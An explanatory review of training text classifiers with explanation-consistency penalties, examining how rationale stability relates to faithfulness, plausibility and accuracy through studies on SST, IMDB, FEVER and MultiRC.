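# Training classifiers to give consistent explanations: effects on rationale stability and accuracy

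## Rationales, stability and the consistency penalty

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or supported or refuted for a factual claim. Many classifiers also come with a rationale, meaning the words or sentences of the input that the model selects, or that an explanation method identifies, as the reason for the prediction. Rationales can be fragile. Replacing one word with a synonym may change the rationale even when the label stays the same. Researchers have tried to remove this fragility by adding an explanation-consistency penalty to the training loss, a term that grows when a model explains two similar inputs differently. Most experiments with this penalty on classifiers date from 2021 to 2023. A related idea, consistency training, trains large language models to behave alike on related inputs.

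The example from here on is this review: "The acting is superb. The plot is gripping. I saw it on a Tuesday." Its correct label is positive. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" is a label-preserving edit, which is a change to the text that should not change the correct label.

### How a classifier comes to have a rationale

The strictest design splits the model in two. A selector reads the whole review and picks some of its words, and a predictor receives only those words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design for neural text models, calling the selector the generator and the predictor the encoder. The model is trained without human labels for which words to select. Its loss is the sum of the prediction error, a penalty for every selected word, and a penalty for every switch between selected and unselected text. The two penalties keep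 the rationale short and push it towards phrases. On the example, such a model might select "acting is superb" and predict positive. On beer reviews, about 96% of the words that the best version selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance.

Each word is either selected or not, which makes the selector and predictor hard to train together with ordinary gradients. Lei and colleagues sampled rationales at random and averaged the results, which is noisy. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided this sampling by training the parts separately. They first trained an ordinary classifier, scored each word by its attention weight or gradient, and kept either the top few words or the highest-scoring continuous stretch. They then trained a new predictor on only those snippets, so it could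 not use any words outside them, even if the scores that chose them were poor. *MIL-BERT* (2026) applies the two-part design to long documents.

A looser design predicts the label and selects the rationale jointly. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) uses one network that reads the entire document. One output layer predicts the label, and another gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. Sentences scoring at least 0.5 form the rationale. An unselected sentence can still affect the label, because the network reads the whole document before either layer is applied. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) also uses a single model, and trains its word scores by feeding altered reviews back into it. The training aims to keep the prediction correct when only the highlighted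 words remain, and to lower the correct label's probability when they are removed. The classification part learns from the unaltered text throughout, so this method should not reduce accuracy as two-part models often do.

The last approach computes attributions after training, without changing the classifier. An attribution is a score for how much a word contributed to the prediction. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each word's numerical representation. LIME, a widely used tool, repeatedly deletes random words from the review, records the predictions, and fits a simple model to them whose coefficients become the scores. SHAP, another widely used tool, estimates how much each word changes the prediction on average when it is added to every possible subset of the other words. Our 14-word review has 16,384 subsets, so in practice the software uses a sample of them. The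 highest-scoring words are then kept as the rationale.

### Four reasons why two explanations may differ

Suppose that after the swap to "excellent" the highlight moves from the acting to the plot. This suggests that the model now relies on different evidence. In a strict selector-predictor model the predictor does, because it sees only the highlighted text, and Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, found that ordinary synonym swaps changed the selection in a sizeable minority of cases. The change is not necessarily a fault, since the review contains two good reasons for the same verdict. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls an explanation sufficient if every input containing it gets the same classification, and allows a single classification to have several sufficient explanations. For example, if a classifier answers positive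 whenever A or B holds, and both hold, then either one is a sufficient explanation.

Noise in the explanation method can produce the same jump even when the model doesn't change. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, kept the classifier and document fixed and varied only the number of samples LIME drew. Similarity to the explanation at the default setting fell by 16 to 28.5% on average, most of all on long film reviews. SHAP-style estimates are also noisy. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reran sampled Shapley scores on text classifiers with different random seeds, and with 25 to 200 samples the rank correlation between runs was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If a sampled explanation changes after a review is edited, rerunning it on the unedited review would show how much of the change could be noise.

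Retraining a classifier can also change its rationales. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. They then compared the quarter of words ranked most important on inputs where both classifiers gave the same answer. For BERT, a standard pretrained language model, on single sentences from film reviews, the overlap was 53% under one gradient method and 63% under SHAP, counting shared words as a fraction of all words on either list. The gradient method uses no random sampling, so noise in the explainer can't account for its result. Zafar and colleagues suggest that one cause is redundancy in the text, since two models may rely on different words when several praise the film. The problem remains when rationales consist of whole sentences.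 In *More Than Words* (2021), the top quarter of sentences was identical for two such BERT models in 53% of longer reviews.

Researchers disagree about whether two models with identical predictions should also have identical attributions. Zafar and colleagues expect them to, and count a mismatch as a failure of the explanation method. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, does not require identical attributions, because different models can reach the same prediction through entirely different internal processes. The second view seems sounder for text as redundant as film reviews, though it makes a bad explanation method harder to detect.

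Finally, the edit may have removed real evidence. If it blanks out "superb", the first sentence no longer describes the quality of the acting. A rationale that moves to the plot is then correct, and penalising that movement would train the model to give a false explanation. Burger and colleagues criticise earlier stability tests because their edits could alter the most important words, which naturally changes the explanation.

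*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement caused by retraining from disagreement caused by explainer noise. It uses one random seed for training and another for the explainer, and varies each while holding the other fixed. The data are tables, such as records of loan applicants and patients, rather than text. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the small datasets and explainer noise more on the large ones, so which to fix first depends on the dataset.

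### The general penalty

Explanation-consistency training minimises, over many pairs of inputs,

**task loss + λ · distance(E(x), E(x′))**

Here x is an input, such as the original review, and x′ is its partner, such as the version with "excellent". The task loss measures how far the model's prediction for x is from the correct label. E(x) and E(x′) are the model's explanations of x and x′, each usually a list of scores with one entry per word or sentence. The distance is zero when the two lists match and grows as they become more different. λ (lambda) is a non-negative number that sets the weight of this distance relative to the task loss. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Replacing E with the model's predictions gives an output-consistency penalty, which encourages similar predictions without comparing the explanations.

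Anyone using the formula has four things to choose.

- **The pairs.** Synonym swaps keep the evidence in place more reliably than random masking does. Atanasova and colleagues, who mask random words, chose a distance that is lenient towards large outliers because a mask may hit an important word.
- **The explanation E.** It has to respond smoothly to the model's weights, or training gets no usable signal. Soft scores qualify. A hard list of selected sentences doesn't, without the sampling tricks described above. If E is a noisy estimate, part of the penalty punishes noise that no change to the model can remove.
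- **The distance.** Common options are the sum of absolute differences, the Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two score lists and ignores their overall size.
- **The weight λ.** Too small and nothing happens; too large and the model gives up accuracy for agreement.

Even with a good distance measure, a consistency score can mislead if it compares the wrong pairs of inputs. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency as the average cosine similarity of SHAP values across all inputs that share a label. But one positive review may praise the acting and another the photography, so their explanations should differ. Sakib and colleagues also acknowledge that the score "inherits explainer noise".

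### Similar scores, different selections

Suppose the joint model scores the review's three sentences 0.90, 0.55 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the rationale consists of the sentences about the acting and the plot. We can compare two possible outcomes after an edit.

| | Acting | Plot | Tuesday | Total absolute difference | Selected at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 | – | acting, plot |
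| Outcome A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | acting |
| Outcome B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 | acting, plot |

In outcome A the scores differ by 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the plot drops out of the rationale. In outcome B they differ by 0.30 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.70, but a reader sees no change. The penalty would therefore be larger for B. B is also the larger change by Euclidean distance (0.15 for A, 0.50 for B) and by cosine similarity (0.996 for A, 0.90 for B).

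Whether a rationale counts as stable depends on the selection rule as much as on the scores. If the rule selects only the best sentence, the result reverses, because A keeps the acting on top while B replaces it with the plot. If it selects the best two, both outcomes are stable. A smaller score distance therefore does not establish that a rationale is more stable, or vice versa.

The same gap appears in real data. On a consumer-credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that almost no pairs of SHAP runs differed by more than a randomised baseline in Euclidean distance, but 10 to 65% did when compared by their top three features, depending on the model and the sampling method. This is probably because a tiny shift can reorder features whose scores are close. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) bases a stability measure on this, counting how far down a ranking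 each score stays clearly apart from the next.

One could also train for separation directly. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) use a reward, weighted by λ, for wide gaps between the scores of the top features and those of the rest, instead of the distance between two explanations. A second term discourages gradients that change quickly from one input to its neighbours. For a threshold, the equivalent would be to push the plot's 0.55 well away from 0.5, since that thin margin made outcome A possible.

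### The selector that explains nothing

The selector can trivially reduce the penalty to zero by giving every sentence of every review the same score. E(x) and E(x′) are then identical for any pair, so the distance between them is zero whatever the value of λ. With a constant score of 0.7 the rationale is always the entire text, and with 0.3 it is always empty. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the explanation least sensitive to small changes in the input is a "vacuous constant explanation".

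Another part of the loss has to rule out the constant solution. In a strict selector-predictor model, the task loss rules out the empty rationale, because a predictor that sees no text can only guess. It doesn't rule out selecting the full text, which is why the penalty per selected word matters. Joint models have weaker protection, since the label layer uses the whole text regardless of the sentence scores. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that their own model drifts towards uniform scores when it has no human-marked rationales to learn from. Human labels do rule out the constant solution, because if annotators marked the mention of the acting but not the mention of Tuesday, a selector that treats them alike is wrong about one of them.

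Yeh and colleagues propose a check that needs no annotators. They change the input, use the explanation to predict how far the output will move, and average the squared error of the prediction. Equal scores imply that deleting the Tuesday sentence matters as much as deleting the praise for the acting, which is false for a working sentiment model. They also show that moderately smoothing an explanation can lower both this error and the sensitivity. Making neighbouring explanations agree more therefore need not make them less accurate about the model, as long as the smoothing is not taken to an extreme.

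### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Rationale stability is how much a rationale stays the same when the input is edited without changing its label or when the model is retrained. If the model highlights the acting both before and after "superb" is changed to "excellent", the rationale is stable under that edit.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation identifies what the prediction depended on. If a classifier has learned from a quirk of its training data to label any review mentioning Tuesday as positive, highlighting "I saw it on a Tuesday" would be faithful, even if readers find it unconvincing.

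Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches the reason a person would give. For the same defective classifier, highlighting "The acting is superb" would be a plausible but false explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that this may be the worst combination. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

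Stability guarantees neither of the others. Zheng and colleagues describe a selector that classifies the whole review itself, then passes on only the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor learns this code and is as accurate as the selector's hidden classifier. For our review the rationale would be "The", which doesn't explain why the review counts as positive. But it is short, it supports an accurate prediction, and it stays the same under any edit that changes neither the verdict nor the opening words, so the task loss, the length penalty and the consistency penalty would all be low.

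It is less clear whether instability proves unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing, an assumption behind much of the field: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If it holds, then when an explanation changes but the input and output barely do, at least one version of the explanation must be unfaithful. But the assumption can fail. If a model relies on a film review's comments about the acting before an edit and its comments about the plot afterwards, but predicts positive both times, a faithful explanation has to change.

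## How often small edits change a sentiment classifier's rationale

In a strict selector-predictor model, a changed rationale means that the predictor receives different words, so the change can't be an error by a separate explanation method. Zheng and colleagues trained two such models and measured how often replacing a word with a natural-sounding synonym changes the selection. They didn't search for the edit that disturbs an explanation most, as an attack would, so their results are closer to what a user would see after rephrasing a sentence.

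### Two selectors and a supply of synonyms

Both models sort sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of 11,855 one-sentence film reviews, into five grades from strongly negative to strongly positive. The policy-gradient model follows the design of Lei and colleagues, in which the selector keeps or drops each word outright and learns from sampled selections. The continuous-relaxation model multiplies each word's numerical representation by a number from 0 to 1 before passing it to the predictor, so a word given 0 is removed. Zheng and colleagues counted any word above 0 as selected.

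They edited one noun, verb or adjective at a time. They hid the word and used BERT to generate 30 words that could fill the gap. They also collected the hidden word's synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They then replaced the hidden word with the word BERT ranked highest among those on both lists. If no word was on both lists, they made no edit. They used BERT to keep the sentence natural and WordNet to preserve its meaning. One edit changed "piece of action moviemaking" to "slice of action moviemaking".

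The WordNet search covered every sense of a word, so "not so much bad as bland" became "not so often bad as bland". Some edits also broke the grammar. In a random sample of ten edits that Zheng and colleagues print, three only change the form of a word, such as "chances" to "chance" or "is" to "be". The experiment therefore partly measures how selectors react to small grammatical errors.

Five graduate students checked 20 edits each. They judged that 91 of the 100 edits left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the original rationale still supported the prediction. Bad edits are therefore too rare to explain most of the rationale changes reported below. Still, a changed rationale isn't necessarily wrong, since a different selection might support the prediction just as well.

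The analysis includes only edits that left the model's prediction unchanged. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises a similar condition in attacks on attribution methods. A deep model's complicated calculation ends in one of a few labels, so two inputs can get the same label through quite different calculations. A change in an attribution could therefore come from either the model or the attribution method, whereas a change in a selector's rationale certainly comes from the model.

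### What the edits changed

| | Continuous relaxation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Share of words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Edits that changed the selection | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Edits that changed it by exactly one word | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of changes on words nobody had edited | 70.4% | 21.7% |

About a third of the edits changed which words the continuous-relaxation model selected, and fewer than a quarter changed which words the policy-gradient model selected. Most changes were small. In a 20-word review, either model would select about five words, and a change would typically add one word to the selection or remove one.

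The two models differed most in where the rationale changes fell. Multiplying out the figures gives about 43 changes per 100 edits for the continuous-relaxation model, 30 of them on unedited words. For the policy-gradient model, it gives about 24 changes, 5 of them on unedited words. The policy-gradient model was less stable on the edited word itself, with about 19 changes against 13. The continuous-relaxation model's greater overall instability therefore comes entirely from changes elsewhere in the sentence, often five or more words from the edit.

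If an edit replaces "strong" with "solid", a selector might reasonably keep one and drop the other, because "solid" is weaker praise. It is harder to see why replacing "writer" with "author" should change whether a distant word is selected. Zheng and colleagues found no clear relationship between the edited word and the words whose selection changed. The changes were spread across most of the test set rather than concentrated in a few fragile sentences.

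Zheng and colleagues also compared parts of speech. In the policy-gradient model, verbs made up 16.6% of selected words but 30.2% of changes, while adverbs made up 12.9% of selected words but only 2.4% of changes. They suggest that adjectives and adverbs are more stable because they carry most of the sentiment. A simpler explanation for adverbs is that the procedure never targeted them, and nearly four-fifths of changes in this model fell on the edited word. Adjectives are better evidence because the procedure did edit them, yet they made up 30.6% of selected words and only 20.6% of changes.

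To test whether people could learn to anticipate the changes, Zheng and colleagues showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten examples of a model's selections before and after an edit. The students then chose between the real selections and a mismatched set for each of 20 new sentence pairs. They got 45 of 80 answers right. Guessing would give 40 on average, and 45 or more about 16% of the time, so the result is no evidence that they understood the selector. But 80 answers are too few to rule out a modest ability, such as being right six times in ten.

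### Why two models cannot establish a trade-off

The continuous-relaxation model was four percentage points more accurate but less stable. Zheng and colleagues say that this may hint at a trade-off between performance and interpretability. If that trade-off exists, any training method that penalises instability would make a classifier more stable but less accurate.

A comparison of two models can't show that more accurate classifiers have less stable rationales. Even if accuracy and stability were unrelated, the more accurate model would be the less stable one half the time.

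The models also differ in several ways at once. Guerreiro and Martins (2021) note in *SPECTRA* that methods based on sampling need careful tuning, so the policy-gradient model may have lost accuracy only because it was poorly tuned. The models also define a selected word differently. In the continuous-relaxation model, a word whose weight rises from 0 to 0.01 counts as newly selected, although it barely changes the predictor's input. A cut-off of 0.1 might have given a different change rate.

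A fairer test would vary one thing within a single design. Zheng and colleagues trained seven policy-gradient models with different penalties on selection, but kept only the one whose share of selected words was closest to that of the continuous-relaxation model, which they trained only once. Measuring accuracy and stability for all seven, with several random seeds each, would have shown whether one rises as the other falls. Without repeated seeds, it is also unclear how much of the gap between 33.5% and 22.6% comes from the designs and how much from chance differences between training runs.

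### Changing the seed instead of the text

In every experiment on consistency penalties, the models trained with and without the penalty come from different training runs, so their rationales would differ somewhat even if the penalty did nothing.

Zafar and colleagues measured this variation by the overlap between the top quarter of words in two rankings. In a 20-word review, the top quarter is five words. Two lists that share four words have six different words between them, so they overlap by 4/6, or 67%. Two that share three overlap by 3/7, or 43%. Random lists would overlap by about 15% on average.

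In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) compared four initialisations using attention weights scaled by their gradients, and found overlaps of 33 to 44%. They then trained four models with extra loss terms. One term, an output-consistency penalty, discourages the prediction from shifting when the word representations move slightly. Another limits the size of the loss's gradient, and a third pulls the model's attention towards its own gradient-based attributions.

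The overlaps rose to between 41 and 56%, and their average rose from 36% to 49%. Accuracy barely changed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 90.1 to 89.7 on SST and from 91.1 to 91.3 on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. None of the added terms compares explanations between seeds, so the better agreement was a side effect. The improvement may not extend to every attribution method, because the training shaped attention directly and the explanations tested were also taken from attention.

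Attention can also be stable without any such training. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) compares attention weights across eight random seeds and describes those on SST as "surprisingly robust", but on a diabetes dataset the weights for the negative class varied widely. The paper compares whole distributions of attention, so its results can't be converted into overlaps of top words.

Comparing two seeds gives only a rough estimate. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) trained 200 copies of a French language model to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and examined only texts to which all 100 gave the same label. For each text, they correlated every model's word scores with the average of the other models' scores.

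They also looked at the seven highest-scoring words in one 51-word text. When training adjusted only the final layer, the top sevens of all 100 models included only ten different words. When training adjusted the whole network, most of the words in the text made the top seven for at least one model. A rationale from a single model trained this way may therefore be one of many that equally accurate models would have given.

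Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used the same approach to find out when seeds matter most. They began with artificial ten-word sentences that always contained the name "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The models classified every sentence correctly, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly, with nearly all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words reduced the agreement only slightly.

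Next they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Accuracy stayed perfect, but the correlation with the average explanation fell to around 0.7 for that class. The explanation method can score only words that are present, so it could not score the absence of "John".

Stability differed most between real tasks. Explanations were more stable when the classifier separated astrophysics from number theory abstracts than when it separated news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, though the tasks also differ in language and text length. Because film reviews are so redundant, a figure from SST may not apply to a task that depends on a few technical terms.

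Using whole sentences instead of words as the units of a rationale doesn't reliably make it more stable. *More Than Words* measures how much sentence rationales and word rationales each overlap across two initialisations, for four models and three datasets. Sentences gave the higher median overlap in eight of the twelve combinations. The four exceptions were all on Wikipedia articles, where the task was to detect promotional writing.

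### The Explanation Stability Score

The consistency score that Sakib and colleagues proposed is called the Explanation Stability Score (ESS). It gives a single number for a whole dataset:

**ESS = (1/N) · Σ cos(S(x₁), S(x₂))**

The sum runs over N pairs of inputs with the same label. S(x) is the list of SHAP values for input x, with one value per word or word piece, and cos is cosine similarity. A pair scores 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

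They computed the score for BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, on IMDB and on SST-2, a version of SST with only positive and negative labels. To test robustness, they gave each word in the reviews a 20% chance of being swapped for a WordNet synonym. The score fell for every model on both datasets.

| Test reviews | SST-2, original | SST-2, paraphrased | IMDB, original | IMDB, paraphrased |
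|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 0.1493 | 0.1342 |
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 0.1893 | 0.1698 |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | 0.0117 | 0.0099 |

For BERT on SST-2, the score falls by 14%, with p = 0.021 in a significance test on 200 samples. Sakib and colleagues interpret this as reduced stability under paraphrase, but the score can't support that interpretation because their algorithm never compares a review with its own paraphrase. It compares originals with other originals, and paraphrases with other paraphrases. The fall therefore shows that the explanations of paraphrased reviews resemble one another less than those of the originals do, but not whether any particular explanation changed.

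There is also little reason to want a high score, since unrelated positive reviews may praise different things. A classifier that finds the same cue in every review of a class, like the one that looks for "John", would score highest. In a sentiment classifier, relying on one cue would suggest a shortcut learned from a quirk of the data.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compares different inputs more sensibly. Its dataset consistency measure also compares one model's explanations for pairs of inputs, but it tests whether the explanations are similar when the model's internal processing is similar. Two reviews that the model processes differently can therefore have different explanations without penalty. A companion measure, rationale consistency, does the same for several models on a single input, and neither measure requires an attacker.

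#### Lining up two different sentences

Cosine similarity multiplies each entry in one list by the entry at the same position in the other. These entries usually correspond for a review and a version with one word swapped, but not for two unrelated reviews, and Sakib and colleagues do not explain how they aligned the lists.

Aligning rationales by word position, with zeros filling the shorter list, can give misleading similarity scores. If a classifier relies entirely on "superb" in both "Superb acting" and "The acting is superb", the similarity is 0 even though the reason is identical, because the word is first in one sentence and fourth in the other. Two reviews with different important words in fourth place would also look alike.

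The other obvious alignment has one entry for every word in the vocabulary. "Superb" would then match "superb" wherever it appeared, but never "excellent". If two reviews both contain "superb" and a paraphrase changes it to "excellent" in one of them, their similarity falls even when "excellent" receives the same score "superb" had. Random synonym swaps make the reviews share fewer words, so they would tend to lower the ESS of even a perfectly stable classifier.

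#### How much of the score is noise?

Sakib and colleagues estimated their SHAP values with KernelSHAP, a sampling method, using 100 model evaluations per review. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable such estimates are for a BERT sentiment classifier. They explained the same restaurant reviews repeatedly with KernelSHAP, changing only the random seed.

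| Samples per review | Rank correlation between runs | Shared words in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 |

With 200 samples, two explanations of the same review by the same model shared about one of their top five words. Independent noise makes any two lists less alike, so explanations of two different reviews would not normally be more similar than two runs on one review. BERT's ESS of 0.11 on SST-2 is within the range that Yang and colleagues found between repeated runs with 25 to 200 samples. The comparison is approximate because rank correlation and cosine similarity are different measures and SHAP is noisier on longer texts. Still, sampling noise could account for much of why the scores are so low. It would affect originals and paraphrases alike, so it doesn't by itself explain the fall in scores between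 them.

A second result from Sakib and colleagues also suggests that their SHAP values were poor. They masked the five words with the largest values in each review and measured the drop in the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. On SST-2 test sentences, the average drop was about 0.02 for BERT and 0.0025 for RoBERTa. Masking the five words that determined a short sentence's sentiment should lower confidence far more. RoBERTa had the highest stability score on those sentences but the smallest drop, so a higher score did not mean that the SHAP values better identified the words the model used.

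More computation reduces the noise. Yang and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.84 with a different sampling method, which took about three minutes per review on a data-centre GPU. Using larger units of text also reduces the noise. When *More Than Words* reran SHAP ten times on each input, the median overlap was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for words, depending on the model and dataset.

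Sakib and colleagues leave training on their score to future work. Using it as a loss would push a classifier to give all positive reviews the same explanation, which is easiest if the classifier ignores most of each review. Pairing each review with its own edited version avoids that pressure. A one-word swap also usually leaves the other words in place, so the word scores for the two versions can be compared one by one.

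## Selecting the same evidence sentences when words are masked

Zheng et al. and Sakib et al. measured how stable rationales are when models aren't trained for stability. In 2021 experiments, Atanasova et al. trained one BERT design with and without an explanation-consistency penalty in the loss. They compared the two versions' labels, their rationales and how much their sentence scores changed when some of the words were masked.

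### From sentence scores to a label

The input is a claim or question followed by a document, usually of more than ten sentences. In one example, the proposed answer to a question about Bernardo's last name is "Smith". The document is a dialogue in which a man addressed as Señor Flynn asks to be called Bernardo, so the correct label is false.

This is the joint model described earlier, with one output layer for the label and another for the sentence scores. The label layer uses a marker token placed before the question, and the sentence layer uses markers placed before each sentence. The sentence layer scores each sentence for every possible label, but the model keeps only the scores for the label it predicts and converts them to the 0–1 range. In the Bernardo example, three sentences reach the threshold of 0.5, with scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9.

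The model then multiplies the label probabilities by the sentence scores, so a label's score rises when sentences score highly for it. Atanasova and colleagues don't specify how they combine the scores of many sentences in this product. In their derivation, they assume that the rest of the document adds no information about the label once the rationale is known. The network doesn't enforce this assumption, because the label layer still uses the whole document.

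Without the penalty, the training loss combines the error in the predicted label with the error in the sentence scores, which is measured against rationales that people marked.

### The Data Consistency loss

Atanasova and colleagues call their explanation-consistency penalty Data Consistency. At each training step, they run the model on the original text and record the sentence scores, p. They replace K randomly chosen words with a mask symbol, run the model again and record the new scores, p′. The full loss is

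**label loss + rationale loss + |p − p′|**

The last term is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. It has no separate weight, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 in the general formula.

They preferred L1 to L2, which squares the differences, because a mask may hide an important word and so rightly change a sentence's score. Suppose that masking moves nine sentence scores by 0.05 each, and a tenth by 0.8 because it hid the one word that made that sentence relevant. The tenth sentence accounts for 64% of the total absolute difference (0.8 of 1.25) but 97% of the total squared difference, so training with L2 would mostly suppress the one change that ought to happen. L1 still discourages that change, but no more strongly than it discourages each of the small ones.

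Such changes are probably common in two of the three datasets. For the fact-checking dataset FEVER and the question-answering dataset MultiRC, Atanasova and colleagues masked ten words in documents that average 326 and 302 words. About 20% of the average FEVER document is marked as evidence, so ten random masks would hide two words of evidence on average and miss the evidence entirely about one time in nine. These edits are not strictly label-preserving. For film reviews, which average 774 words, they masked a single word. This is a very mild edit and an odd setting, since they list 2, 5 and 10 as the values they tried.

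### Results with human rationales

All three datasets come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the evidence for each label.

- **FEVER** asks whether a Wikipedia document supports or refutes a claim. The ERASER version leaves out claims without enough evidence and claims whose evidence is spread over several documents. It has 6,111 test claims.
- **MultiRC** asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. It has 4,848 test items, and the evidence often spans several sentences.
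- **Movies** asks whether a long film review is positive or negative. It has only 200 test reviews.

The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations for the first three measures. "Both correct" is the percentage of test items with the right label and a complete rationale.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1, no penalty | 89.3 ± 0.4 | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.4 |
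| Label F1, penalty | 89.7 ± 0.5 | 71.7 ± 0.6 | 90.0 ± 0.7 |
| Rationale F1, no penalty | 93.9 ± 0.1 | 78.3 ± 0.1 | 73.8 ± 0.5 |
| Rationale F1, penalty | 94.4 ± 0.0 | 79.4 ± 0.5 | 74.0 ± 0.8 |
| Both correct, no penalty | 80.1 ± 0.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 | 59.4 ± 0.6 |
| Both correct, penalty | 80.8 ± 0.5 | 19.3 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 1.7 |
| Change in sentence scores under masking, no penalty | 3.68 | 7.83 | 2.34 |
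| Change in sentence scores under masking, penalty | 2.56 | 3.01 | 1.72 |

The penalty did not reduce label F1 on any dataset, but it is less certain whether it raised it. The gains on FEVER and MultiRC are about as large as the spread between seeds. The gain on Movies is well outside that spread but amounts to about five reviews out of 200. A plain BERT classifier that gives no rationales scores 90.1 on Movies, so the penalty only brought the joint model back to the level of ordinary training.

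The rationale results are strongest on MultiRC, where the share of items with both a correct label and a complete rationale rose by about three points. Precision rose from 78.0 to 79.9 and recall only from 78.6 to 79.0, so the model improved mainly by selecting fewer irrelevant sentences. In one example, the question is which colours a girl called Lucy used in a drawing. Without the penalty, the model selected the two sentences that mention purple and yellow, plus one saying that she draws her family. With the penalty, it selected only the two relevant sentences. It labelled the answer correctly both times.

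MultiRC is also the only dataset on which the 0.5 threshold determined which sentences were evaluated as the rationale. For FEVER and Movies, Atanasova and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring sentence, so extra sentences could not lower the model's score.

Rationale F1 is a poor indicator of stability on Movies. *Why do you think that?* (2020), whose models Atanasova and colleagues use for comparison, reports an average of 8.7 marked rationales per review. In 1,597 of the 1,600 training reviews, a single sentence is enough to justify the label. A model could therefore switch from one marked sentence to another after every edit without losing rationale F1.

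#### The reported gain of 2.5 points

Atanasova and colleagues write that Data Consistency improved rationales most on all three datasets, by up to 2.5 F1 points, but their results table doesn't support this. The largest gain in rationale F1 is 1.1 points, on MultiRC, which is the figure to cite for better rationales. On Movies, a different loss did better. The published version (2022) and Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), contain the same sentence and table. The 2.5 figure may have come from the label results, where Data Consistency raised F1 on Movies by 2.6 points and the text again gives "up to 2.5".

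### How much more stable did the explanations become?

When words were masked, the sentence scores changed 30% less on FEVER, 62% less on MultiRC and 26% less on Movies. The penalty therefore worked as intended on unseen test documents.

These numbers are hard to interpret in absolute terms. A sentence score lies between 0 and 1, so a change of 7.83 can't refer to one sentence. If it is a sum over sentences, the scores in a typical MultiRC passage of about 14 sentences would each move by more than half their range when ten words are masked. That seems too much for a model whose rationales match the human ones fairly well. The figures may instead use raw scores, before conversion to the 0–1 range, but Atanasova and colleagues don't state the unit, so only the relative reductions are safe to compare.

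They also don't report how often the selected sentences changed, and smaller score movements don't guarantee fewer changes. On FEVER and Movies, the selection changes only if another sentence's score overtakes the top one, so a 30% reduction in score movement could prevent many such changes or almost none.

The test masked words at random, as the training did. Atanasova and colleagues describe it as a control experiment, since they expected an improvement in a property they had trained for. It doesn't show whether rationales would also remain stable under synonym swaps like those Zheng and colleagues used.

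Stability across seeds is also unknown. Atanasova and colleagues left out a property that compares the explanations of two models because training a second model takes a lot of resources. However, they trained each version with three seeds and used the resulting models only to average the results. They could have compared the rationales of those three models on the same documents without further training.

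Label confidence also became steadier under masking. Its average change fell from 0.03 to 0.02 on FEVER, from 0.09 to 0.05 on MultiRC and from 0.04 to 0.01 on Movies. The penalty compares only sentence scores, but these feed into the label, and both outputs share one network. Some of the benefit could therefore come from steadier predictions rather than steadier explanations.

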